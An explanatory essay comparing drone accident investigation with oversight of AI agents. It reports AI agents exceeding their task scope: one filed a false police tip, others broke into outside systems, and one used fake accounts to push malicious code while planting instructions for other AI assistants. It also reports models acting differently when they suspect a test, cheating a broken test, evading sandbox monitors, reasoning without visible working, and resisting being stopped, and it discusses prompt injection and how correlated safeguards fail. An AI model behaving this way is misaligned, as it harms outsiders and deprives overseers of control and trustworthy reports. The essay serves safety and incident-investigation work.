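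The police site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, so no detective spent time on it. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after Claude submitted it. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

During the 81 days, Anthropic was slow first to find the tip and then to tell the police. A company can shorten the first delay with better monitoring and the second with a rule about whom to inform and when. Neither delay did much harm here, because the spam filter caught the tip. If the tip had reached a detective, a prompt call from Anthropic would have been the quickest way to get it withdrawn.

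Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published two days after that notice, places the tip in the category of submitting sensitive forms. The other three categories are running commands on a server through a software flaw, bypassing a token or fee that protected data, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a web tool. Anthropic judged that all the cases had minimal real-world impact. It notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House.

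The company attributes most of the cases to "persistence", meaning the model worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. The false tip doesn't fit that description well, because no restriction was blocking the model and it completed its task in a way nobody had thought to forbid.

### Detecting failures as they happen

The model sent the tip in a single tool call, so only a check before that call could have prevented it. Anthropic built its monitor for internal evaluations to detect attempts to escape from a test environment, and a model filling in a public form would probably not look like one. In October Anthropic switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. Cutting access first and testing the monitoring before restoring it is the right order, because the company does not have to assume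 that a new monitor works.

Alarms are hard to tune when failures are rare, because even a monitor that seems accurate can raise mostly false ones. Suppose a monitor had watched the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's July review, caught 90% of the six break-ins and wrongly flagged one in 1,000 harmless runs. It would have raised about 146 alarms, five or six of them real. That is about 26 false alarms for each real one, and someone who had checked that many false alarms in a row might well dismiss the next alarm.

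Reviewers can sort alarms in two stages. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes widening a search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and picked out 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude then reviewed those, which would have taken people more than 150,000 hours at one minute each.

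The wider scan found the incidents already known and no others as serious. This is somewhat reassuring, but the second stage used a model from the same family as the ones under investigation, and it may share their blind spots. If a model wrongly concludes that a real company is part of an exercise, another model reading its reasoning might make the same mistake. The company that ran the scan could test for this by adding transcripts with known break-ins and counting how many the reviewing model finds.

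### What the law requires companies to report

US rules for small drones require the pilot to report an accident to the FAA within ten days if it causes a serious injury or more than $500 of damage to someone else's property. Laws on AI incidents are newer and have a higher threshold for reporting.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to inform an authority such as the police. The definition covers loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, theft of a model that leads to death or injury, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. New York's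 RAISE Act, signed three months later, requires developers to report within 72 hours.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" to report serious incidents without undue delay. The accompanying voluntary code of practice asks for a first report within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death.

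The Philadelphia tip would almost certainly not have met these thresholds. The break-ins at other organisations come closer to the European definition, but they would probably not have counted in California because they injured nobody. So the most instructive agent cases of 2026 are largely ones that companies chose to disclose. Aviation has long collected reports of near misses as well as accidents, because near misses reveal the same faults with less harm. The shore team's earlier control failures at Point Mugu would have been worth reporting even if the drone had missed.

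The deadlines also start when the company learns of the incident, so they never start for a company that never reads its logs. A reporting law therefore needs a duty to monitor alongside it.

### Preserving the evidence

Investigators can use only the evidence that survives. A Predator disappeared in May 2009 after losing its return link, and the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force officials release Predator accident report* (2009) records that searchers never located a crash site. Task & Purpose reports that when another crew had to ditch an MQ-9 in the Mediterranean after an engine failure, nobody recovered the wreckage, leaving few clues to why the engine failed. A ground station can record only what the aircraft sends. The Airspeeder had no recorder, and people disturbed some of the evidence after it crashed.

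An agent leaves no wreckage, but it can leave a much fuller record than most drones if the company keeps it.

| Evidence | What it shows | How a company may lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls and their results | What the agent did, and in what order | The program deletes the temporary machine when the job ends |
| Model version and full instructions | Whether the behaviour recurs in a rerun | Someone updates the model or edits the instructions |
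| Permissions and credentials in force | What else the agent could have reached | Staff cancel keys without noting what they opened |
| Records of the systems it acted on | Whether the company's own log is complete | The owner deletes old records before hearing of the problem |

The last row shows a practical reason to notify victims early. If an outside organisation keeps its access logs for 60 days, a warning after 81 days comes too late for anyone to check what the agent did there.

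The agent should not be able to change its own log, so the surrounding program should send each entry to a separate system as soon as it is recorded. Investigators can then restart the job from the moment before the mistake and run it 100 times, which is impossible with a crashed aircraft. The reruns may differ, so the number that go wrong is more informative than any single one. They need a copy of the original systems that is isolated from the real ones, or they may cause the same incident again.

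### Who should investigate

The Navy investigated its own accident at Point Mugu and was hard on itself. Harris questioned whether the shore team could continue to serve the fleet's ships, and took administrative action against the ship's captain and three of the crew. But the public learned of this from a redacted copy of the report, obtained through a freedom-of-information request, according to Claims Journal (2014). The Navy withheld details of the penalties, citing privacy laws.

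U.S. military services often run two investigations after a crash. One supports legal and administrative decisions, and the other looks only for safety lessons. In a witness interview included in a U.S. Marine Corps (2018) report, an officer explains the difference and the rule that statements to the safety board stay privileged. That privilege keeps the most candid account from outsiders. The Naval Safety Command's public reading room lists "None" under redacted safety investigation reports.

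AI companies still do most of the investigating of their own incidents. In a test run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. The institute had deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared alongside a separate report by the institute. Two reports were better than one because each body could correct the other, but neither was disinterested, since Anthropic had built the model and the institute had set up the test.

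Bringing in outside investigators helped Anthropic even before they began their analysis. The company had agreed to let METR investigate its earlier incidents, and while assembling transcripts for METR in August, it found a batch that its July search had missed. According to SecurityWeek, this batch contained a fourth break-in, from January 2026, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

About ten years ago the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board, modelled on the NTSB. Such a board would have legal powers to obtain evidence and would publish its findings, but it would not regulate or punish companies. Keeping it separate from the regulator matters because the regulator may have contributed to the accident, as the UK Civil Aviation Authority did at Goodwood. The institute's test is a similar case in AI.

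If agents produce far too many incidents for one board, it could investigate only some of them, as the NTSB has always done with drone crashes. Skilled staff are scarce, and most work for the companies they would investigate. The NTSB handles this by letting manufacturers supply experts for the fact-finding while its own staff write the analysis, which could also work for AI. Companies will also resist handing over model weights and security details, but a board could keep those confidential and still publish the cause of an incident.

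Publishing findings quickly enough is a harder problem. The full report on the first Watchkeeper crash came out after the second crash, and an AI company might replace its model several times in the time such a report takes. The board would need to publish early warnings within weeks, as aviation investigators can, and the full analysis later. Even a late report would have some value, because permissions, stop controls and approval screens change more slowly than models.

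The closest American precedent, the Cyber Safety Review Board, did not last. The government set it up in 2022 to examine major computer break-ins. Its members came from government and industry, and it had no power to compel testimony. In 2024 it published a report that severely criticized Microsoft's security. In January 2025 the new administration dismissed the board's members while they were investigating another intrusion. An AI board created by executive order could lose its members the same way, so anyone who wants a lasting one should seek legislation.

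Investigators should also check whether the cause has appeared before, as the inquiries into the 2017 Watchkeeper crashes were ordered to do. Otherwise, investigators looking at a single accident may mistake a recurring fault for bad luck. For AI agents, this means searching old logs for the same sequence of actions, then searching again a few months after the fix.

### What the accident record can support

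Statistical studies of drone accidents differ on the main cause. Anthony Tvaryanas and colleagues (2006) analysed 221 American military drone mishaps over ten years and found that 60% involved human factors in operations. Graham Wild, John Murray and Glenn Baxter (2016) collected 152 civil accidents and incidents from 2006 to 2015 and attributed 64% to equipment problems.

Both percentages can be right for their own samples, because military and civil drones differ, and so do the events recorded for each. The categories also overlap, so one researcher could count the Nogales crash as an equipment problem and another could count it as a human one. Neither percentage is a sound basis for deciding how much to spend on training AI supervisors and how much on better software.

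The entries vary in quality. CHIRP (2025), a bulletin on drone safety, describes a drone that struck two parked aircraft at White Waltham Airfield during a test of new tracking software. The operator investigated the accident itself and concluded that the software had commanded too much thrust. That is plausible, and the operator took 13 safety actions, but an operator may be slow to see faults in its own management. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Northrop BQM-74 Chukar, Saturday 16 November 2013*, a user-written entry on the Chancellorsville strike, lists the ship as both the drone's departure airport and its destination, although the team on shore had launched it.

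Databases of AI incidents have similar weaknesses. The AI-written summary in OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) dates the break-ins to between April and July and attributes them to misconfigured test environments. Anthropic has since added the January case and also found faults in the models' judgement, so any count of causes based on the entry will be outdated.

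Rates are harder still to work out, because that requires a count of the times when nothing went wrong. Few civil drone operators publish their flight hours. Anthropic published how many transcripts it searched, but the rate depends heavily on which runs are included in the total. Four incidents among 481 million transcripts is a very low rate, but most of those runs had no chance to reach an outside system. The UK institute's nine in 43 is about one in five, for one model on one kind of task with internet access turned on. For someone deploying an agent, the most useful total is the number of runs in which it had both the access and a reason to misuse it, but no company has published that number.

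The record is much stronger on how accidents happen than on how often they happen. One well-documented crash is enough to prove that a crew can mistake a real approach for a radar artefact, or that an unused switch can stop a working aircraft. A company can look for the same mechanism in its own systems without knowing how common it is elsewhere, and can run tests to measure how often it occurs there.

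## Where the comparison fails: hostile interference and machines that reason about their overseers

Nobody was trying to bring down the Orca over Warwickshire, and its flight computer behaved the same whether or not anyone was watching. Nearly all the drone accidents described so far were like that. An AI agent may meet people who want to misuse it, and the model inside it can reason about its supervisors. Both differences weaken the case for borrowing aviation's methods, which rests on six premises:

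1. Faults strike independently of the safeguards.
2. Behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in use.
3. The machine does nothing to keep itself running.
4. It runs out of fuel.
5. It is one object in one place.
6. Physics limits its speed.

Investigators rarely spell out these conditions, because most aircraft meet most of them without anyone having to arrange it. Whether an agent meets them often depends on the source of the trouble. An accidental fault, such as a broken data feed, doesn't adapt to the safeguards, but an outside attacker looks for the weakest one. A model's own reasoning can also lead it to exceed a limit when all the equipment works and nobody is attacking.

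### Safeguards that fail together

Suppose a monitor and a manager both check the refund agent's payments, and each misses one bad payment in 100. If their failures are independent, both miss the same payment once in 10,000. But suppose a tenth of each one's failures have a cause that defeats both. A standard estimate in reliability engineering is then

P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

where p is how often each safeguard fails and β is the share of failures with a common cause. With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the result is 0.00108, or about once in 900.

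Almost all of these joint failures come from the shared cause, so adding a third safeguard with the same weakness barely helps. All three would still fail together about once in 1,000, whereas three independent safeguards would fail together once in a million. Reducing shared causes from 10% of failures to 1% helps more, because two safeguards would then fail together about once in 5,000.

The assumption that safeguards are independent of the systems they check was doubtful for drones too. In Orlando, one wrong entry put both the flight paths and the geofence in the wrong place, and at Goodwood the kill switch was in the same box as the flight controller.

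For the refund agent, the most likely shared cause of failure is the agent's own summary. If the monitor and the manager both rely on it, one misleading sentence can get a bad payment past both. The company could have the monitor read the payment system's records and the manager read the customer's original message. It could then test the safeguards by submitting 10,000 bad payments on dummy accounts. About one payment would get past both safeguards if they were independent, compared with about 11 if they had the shared weakness.

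Some shared causes go back to training. Anthropic found in spring 2026 that some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised a model's written reasoning. The company tries to avoid this because it may teach a model to hide its actual reasoning. Such an error could make a model behave worse and also leave less evidence for a monitor that reads its reasoning.

Failure rates measured in normal work are a poor guide to failure rates under attack. A monitor that misses one bad payment in 100 may miss the same kind every time, and an attacker who discovers which kind can keep sending it.

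### Jamming and false satellite signals

Jamming drowns out a radio link with noise. A drone whose control link is jammed begins its lost-link procedure, so the attacker chooses when that procedure starts. Spoofing, a more ambitious attack, uses false satellite signals to make the aircraft miscalculate its position. The aircraft may then fly to the wrong place even though it is following the correct procedure.

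In December 2011 Iran displayed an RQ-170, a stealth surveillance drone that the United States had been flying from Afghanistan, and said it had captured the aircraft electronically. An Iranian engineer told the *Christian Science Monitor* that Iran had jammed the drone's links and then used false satellite signals to make it land. American officials blamed a malfunction. Sceptics noted that military receivers can use encrypted signals, which are much harder to imitate than civilian ones. Fern and colleagues mention the loss only as a case in which a drone did not follow its lost-link procedure as its crew expected, a description that fits either account.

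The public evidence does not settle the dispute, but spoofing a civilian drone is possible. In June 2012, University of Texas researchers used false signals to make a small unmanned helicopter descend in a test at White Sands, New Mexico.

The Iranian account also describes a combined attack that designers should plan for whether or not it happened in 2011. Jamming cuts the pilot's link to the aircraft, which then follows an automatic procedure that relies on a satellite position the attacker can falsify. The aircraft can check that position against one from its inertial sensors, which track its movements without any outside signal. Inertial estimates drift over time, so the check catches large errors better than small ones.

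### Planted instructions

An agent can be deceived through the text it reads. A language model receives its manager's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, with no completely reliable way to keep the two apart. A customer's email to the refund agent might contain a sentence worded like an order from the manager, and the model may follow it. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*.

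| Attack on a drone | Counterpart for an agent | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming the control link | Cutting off the approver or the monitor | A fallback that gives the machine less authority to pursue its task |
| Sending false commands | Posing as the manager | Accept only commands with a valid digital signature |
| Sending false satellite positions | Putting false facts in a document | Check against a source the attacker does not control |
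| No close counterpart | Planting instructions in material the agent has to read | Limit what the agent can do |

The first three defences work for both machines. They also show why counting silence as approval, as HiveMQ's default does, is risky wherever somebody might want the approver to be unreachable.

Planted instructions are harder to handle because the agent can't ignore their source. A satellite receiver can discard a signal that fails a check and navigate without it for a while, but the refund agent has to read customers' emails to do its job. A signature on an email proves who sent it, but doesn't show whether the model will treat a sentence in it as an order. Filters catch some planted instructions, but the company should assume that one will eventually get through. If the payment system refuses any refund above $200, a deceived agent can still make bad payments, but only small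 ones.

### The UK AI Security Institute's July incident

In the UK AI Security Institute's (UK AISI's) hacking test, agents with open internet access went beyond their task with no outside attacker involved. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems on 28 July 2026. Lagonsin's *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (2026) reports that the institute reviewed 122 runs across seven models and found 19 out-of-scope actions.

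In the most serious run, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. It also tried to plant instructions for other AI coding assistants, so an agent can carry out this kind of attack as well as be targeted by it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

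During the run, the model described the people it was targeting as simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether better information would have stopped the model. They restarted the job in a simulation, from a summary written just before the model submitted the code, and added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test.

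As the researchers made more additions, the model more often answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when they let it continue the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. Most of the other models tested showed a similar gap between answers and actions. So a manager can't find out what an agent will do by asking it.

A plain order worked much better. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model attacked in 3 of 25 samples (12%). That is still far too high a rate for attacks on a stranger. The improvement agrees with Sun and colleagues' finding that an explicit stop was the most important part of a handover note.

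The researchers also listed 15 kinds of justification from the model that they considered clearly invalid, and all of them supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. For example, the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and the model often concluded from this that the maintainer was an AI. A human who uses such an assistant would have the same file. Random errors would sometimes have supported the view that the maintainer was real. Like Anthropic, the researchers call this pattern motivated reasoning. They suspect that it comes from training that favours finishing the task, but they had too little information about the training to be confident.

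An agent's motivated reasoning undermines a monitor's independence. Järviniemi and colleagues report, citing Anthropic's analysis of its own test incident with Mythos 5, that the company's after-the-event monitor would probably not have flagged the model, because the model's reasoning would have seemed to justify its actions. A check on where the agent's network traffic was going would not have depended on that reasoning.

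### When a model suspects a test

Drone tests can mislead, as the Airspeeder's kill switch test did. But the crew could have made that test more realistic, and the aircraft would not have behaved differently because it was being tested, whereas a language model might. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview, partly because the model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer.

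Later Claude models did much better than Mythos 5 in UK AISI's follow-up test, which put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises:

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason in its reasoning when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
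| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros mean different things. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to fail, so a more capable model with the same tendencies might attempt it.

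The improvement in the Claude models is also hard to interpret. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation, a test of its conduct, in only 2% of its runs, while the newer Claude models did so far more often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether better training or test awareness explains the improvement. UK AISI's researchers were more cautious and could not confidently credit training.

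The problem has since become worse. UK AISI found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, a result it published with *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). This is not misconduct in itself, since the model was right, and Anthropic encourages its models to behave the same way whether or not they suspect a test.

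A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters if it changes what the model does. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the jobs it thinks are real and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs, it will misbehave in only 0.4% of them. A company that relied on that figure would underestimate the rate in real work by a factor of up to 25.

Simulations can also overestimate the danger, because a model that thinks its targets are simulated may attack more readily than it would attack real people. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of the simulated runs that its tools' results were fabricated, so its 32% may be too high an estimate of its conduct on the real internet.

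Anthropic's investigators look inside a model for signs that it is treating a situation as a test and letting this affect a substantive choice. They found such signs in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic barely estimates whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. The objection is fair, because without that estimate nobody can correct the test results.

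Engineers have dealt before with machines that recognise tests. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they lasted. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on the road. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that behaviour deliberately, whereas a model may pick it up in training, but measuring real use is a similar remedy. A company can take finished jobs from its agent's logs, apply the same criteria as in the tests and compare the failure rates. This works best for minor failures, because situations that could prompt serious ones are rare in ordinary work.

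Monitoring real use is getting harder as well. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that let people monitor agents are weakening, some faster than they had expected. One such property is models' need to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out its working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes.

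UK AISI also asked models to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. These figures measure ability, because the researchers asked the models to escape. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex steps.

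### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's case that its models are safe enough to use rests partly on such tests. In August 2026 the company judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to be low. METR examined that judgement in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, based mainly on the models' still limited abilities and less on the company's safeguards and alignment training.

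METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

The review was light. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication. METR says that Anthropic redacted nothing and that no conclusion changed.

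The argument that a system is safe because its abilities are limited holds only while they stay limited. A regulator can let a crew fly a small drone with an unreliable return function if its battery cannot take it as far as the nearest town, but that permission has to end when someone fits a bigger battery. AI companies make their models more capable every few months. The argument also needs accurate measurements of ability. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may have stronger hidden abilities, and that test awareness may be more common, than the company believes. If a model performed differently when it suspected a test, the measurements of its ability and of its conduct could both be wrong for the same reason.

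### Fuel, copies and speed

In some experiments, language models have acted to avoid being stopped, which is another reason to have a way of stopping an agent that does not go through the model. Agents can also keep running for ordinary reasons, as when OpenClaw's program resumed interrupted tasks after a restart.

The crew had lost all control of the Airspeeder, but its flight ended when the battery ran down. An agent has no such limit, but a company can impose one by capping its spending. If each of the refund agent's calls costs 2 cents and it makes 30 a minute, a budget of $20 runs out after 1,000 calls, or about 33 minutes. Credentials that expire, as under a lease, limit the time directly.

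A cap on running costs does not limit the damage an agent can do with a single call, which is all the agent at PocketOS used to delete a database. The refund agent therefore also needs a daily cap on its total payouts. If 500 copies are running, they should share that cap.

An agent is not one object in one place, mainly because it can be copied. A drone swarm is not a single object either, but observers can count its aircraft. The maintainer in UK AISI's incident faced several accounts that seemed to belong to different people but all came from one agent. The same model may also be working for thousands of companies, so a weakness in it can cause failures at all of them. Aviation regulators can ground every aircraft of a faulty type. A developer can likewise withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall one that people have downloaded.

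An aircraft takes time to reach anything it could harm, which gives its supervisors a chance to respond, though they rarely notice this advantage. The Navy's Fire Scout had to fly 20 nautical miles to reach the restricted airspace around Washington, and radar could follow it on the way. An AI agent crosses no such distance, and its first contact with another organisation's system may be the harmful one. A company can slow the agent down by capping its calls per minute and holding irreversible actions for an hour. It can also restore some of the protection that distance gives by blocking connections to any system not on an approved list.

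### How much ordinary causes explain

Someone running an agent might object that focusing on machine reasoning distracts from simpler problems, and much of the record supports them. At PocketOS, a token allowed far more than its owner had intended. All four break-ins that Anthropic found in its own tests happened in exercises built by one partner and mistakenly connected to the internet. At UK AISI, a configuration error made a test impossible to solve, and the model tried to cheat by running code on an outside service. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

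Fixing the set-up would have prevented every one of these incidents, regardless of the model's reasoning. UK AISI drew the same conclusion about its July incident. It tightened internet access and added real-time monitoring before resuming most of its tests, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

But a set-up error explains only what the model was able to do. Anthropic told Congress that its incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and did not show misaligned goals. It later withdrew from that position, according to a critic's list reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that it could have handled the matter better.

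The models' faults may also have ordinary causes. In April Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the tasks as broken, easy to cheat on or otherwise flawed. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed tasks in use for longer. Better quality control, which aviation does well, should therefore improve the models' judgement somewhat.

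### Which premises survive

| Premise | Accidental faults | Outside attackers | The model's own reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults are independent of safeguards | Partly, if the safeguards share little | No | No |
| Tests predict use | Yes, if conditions match | Only for attacks someone has tried | Uncertain while models recognise tests |
| It does nothing to keep itself running | Mostly, apart from automatic restarts | No | Not safe to assume |
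| It runs out of fuel | If the company sets caps and expiry times | Same | Same |
| It is one object in one place | No | No | No |
| Its speed is limited | If the company sets rate limits and delays | Same | Same |

None of the six holds for agents without qualification. The limits set by fuel and speed are the easiest to restore. A limit enforced by the payment system works against all three sources of failure, provided neither the agent nor the attacker can change it. No setting can restore the independence of safeguards or the value of tests in the same way.

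The company should therefore set its limits as if the model's judgement had already failed. Before letting the refund agent pay out up to $5,000 a day, the company should ask whether it could afford to lose that much on a day when the agent, the monitor and the manager were all wrong.
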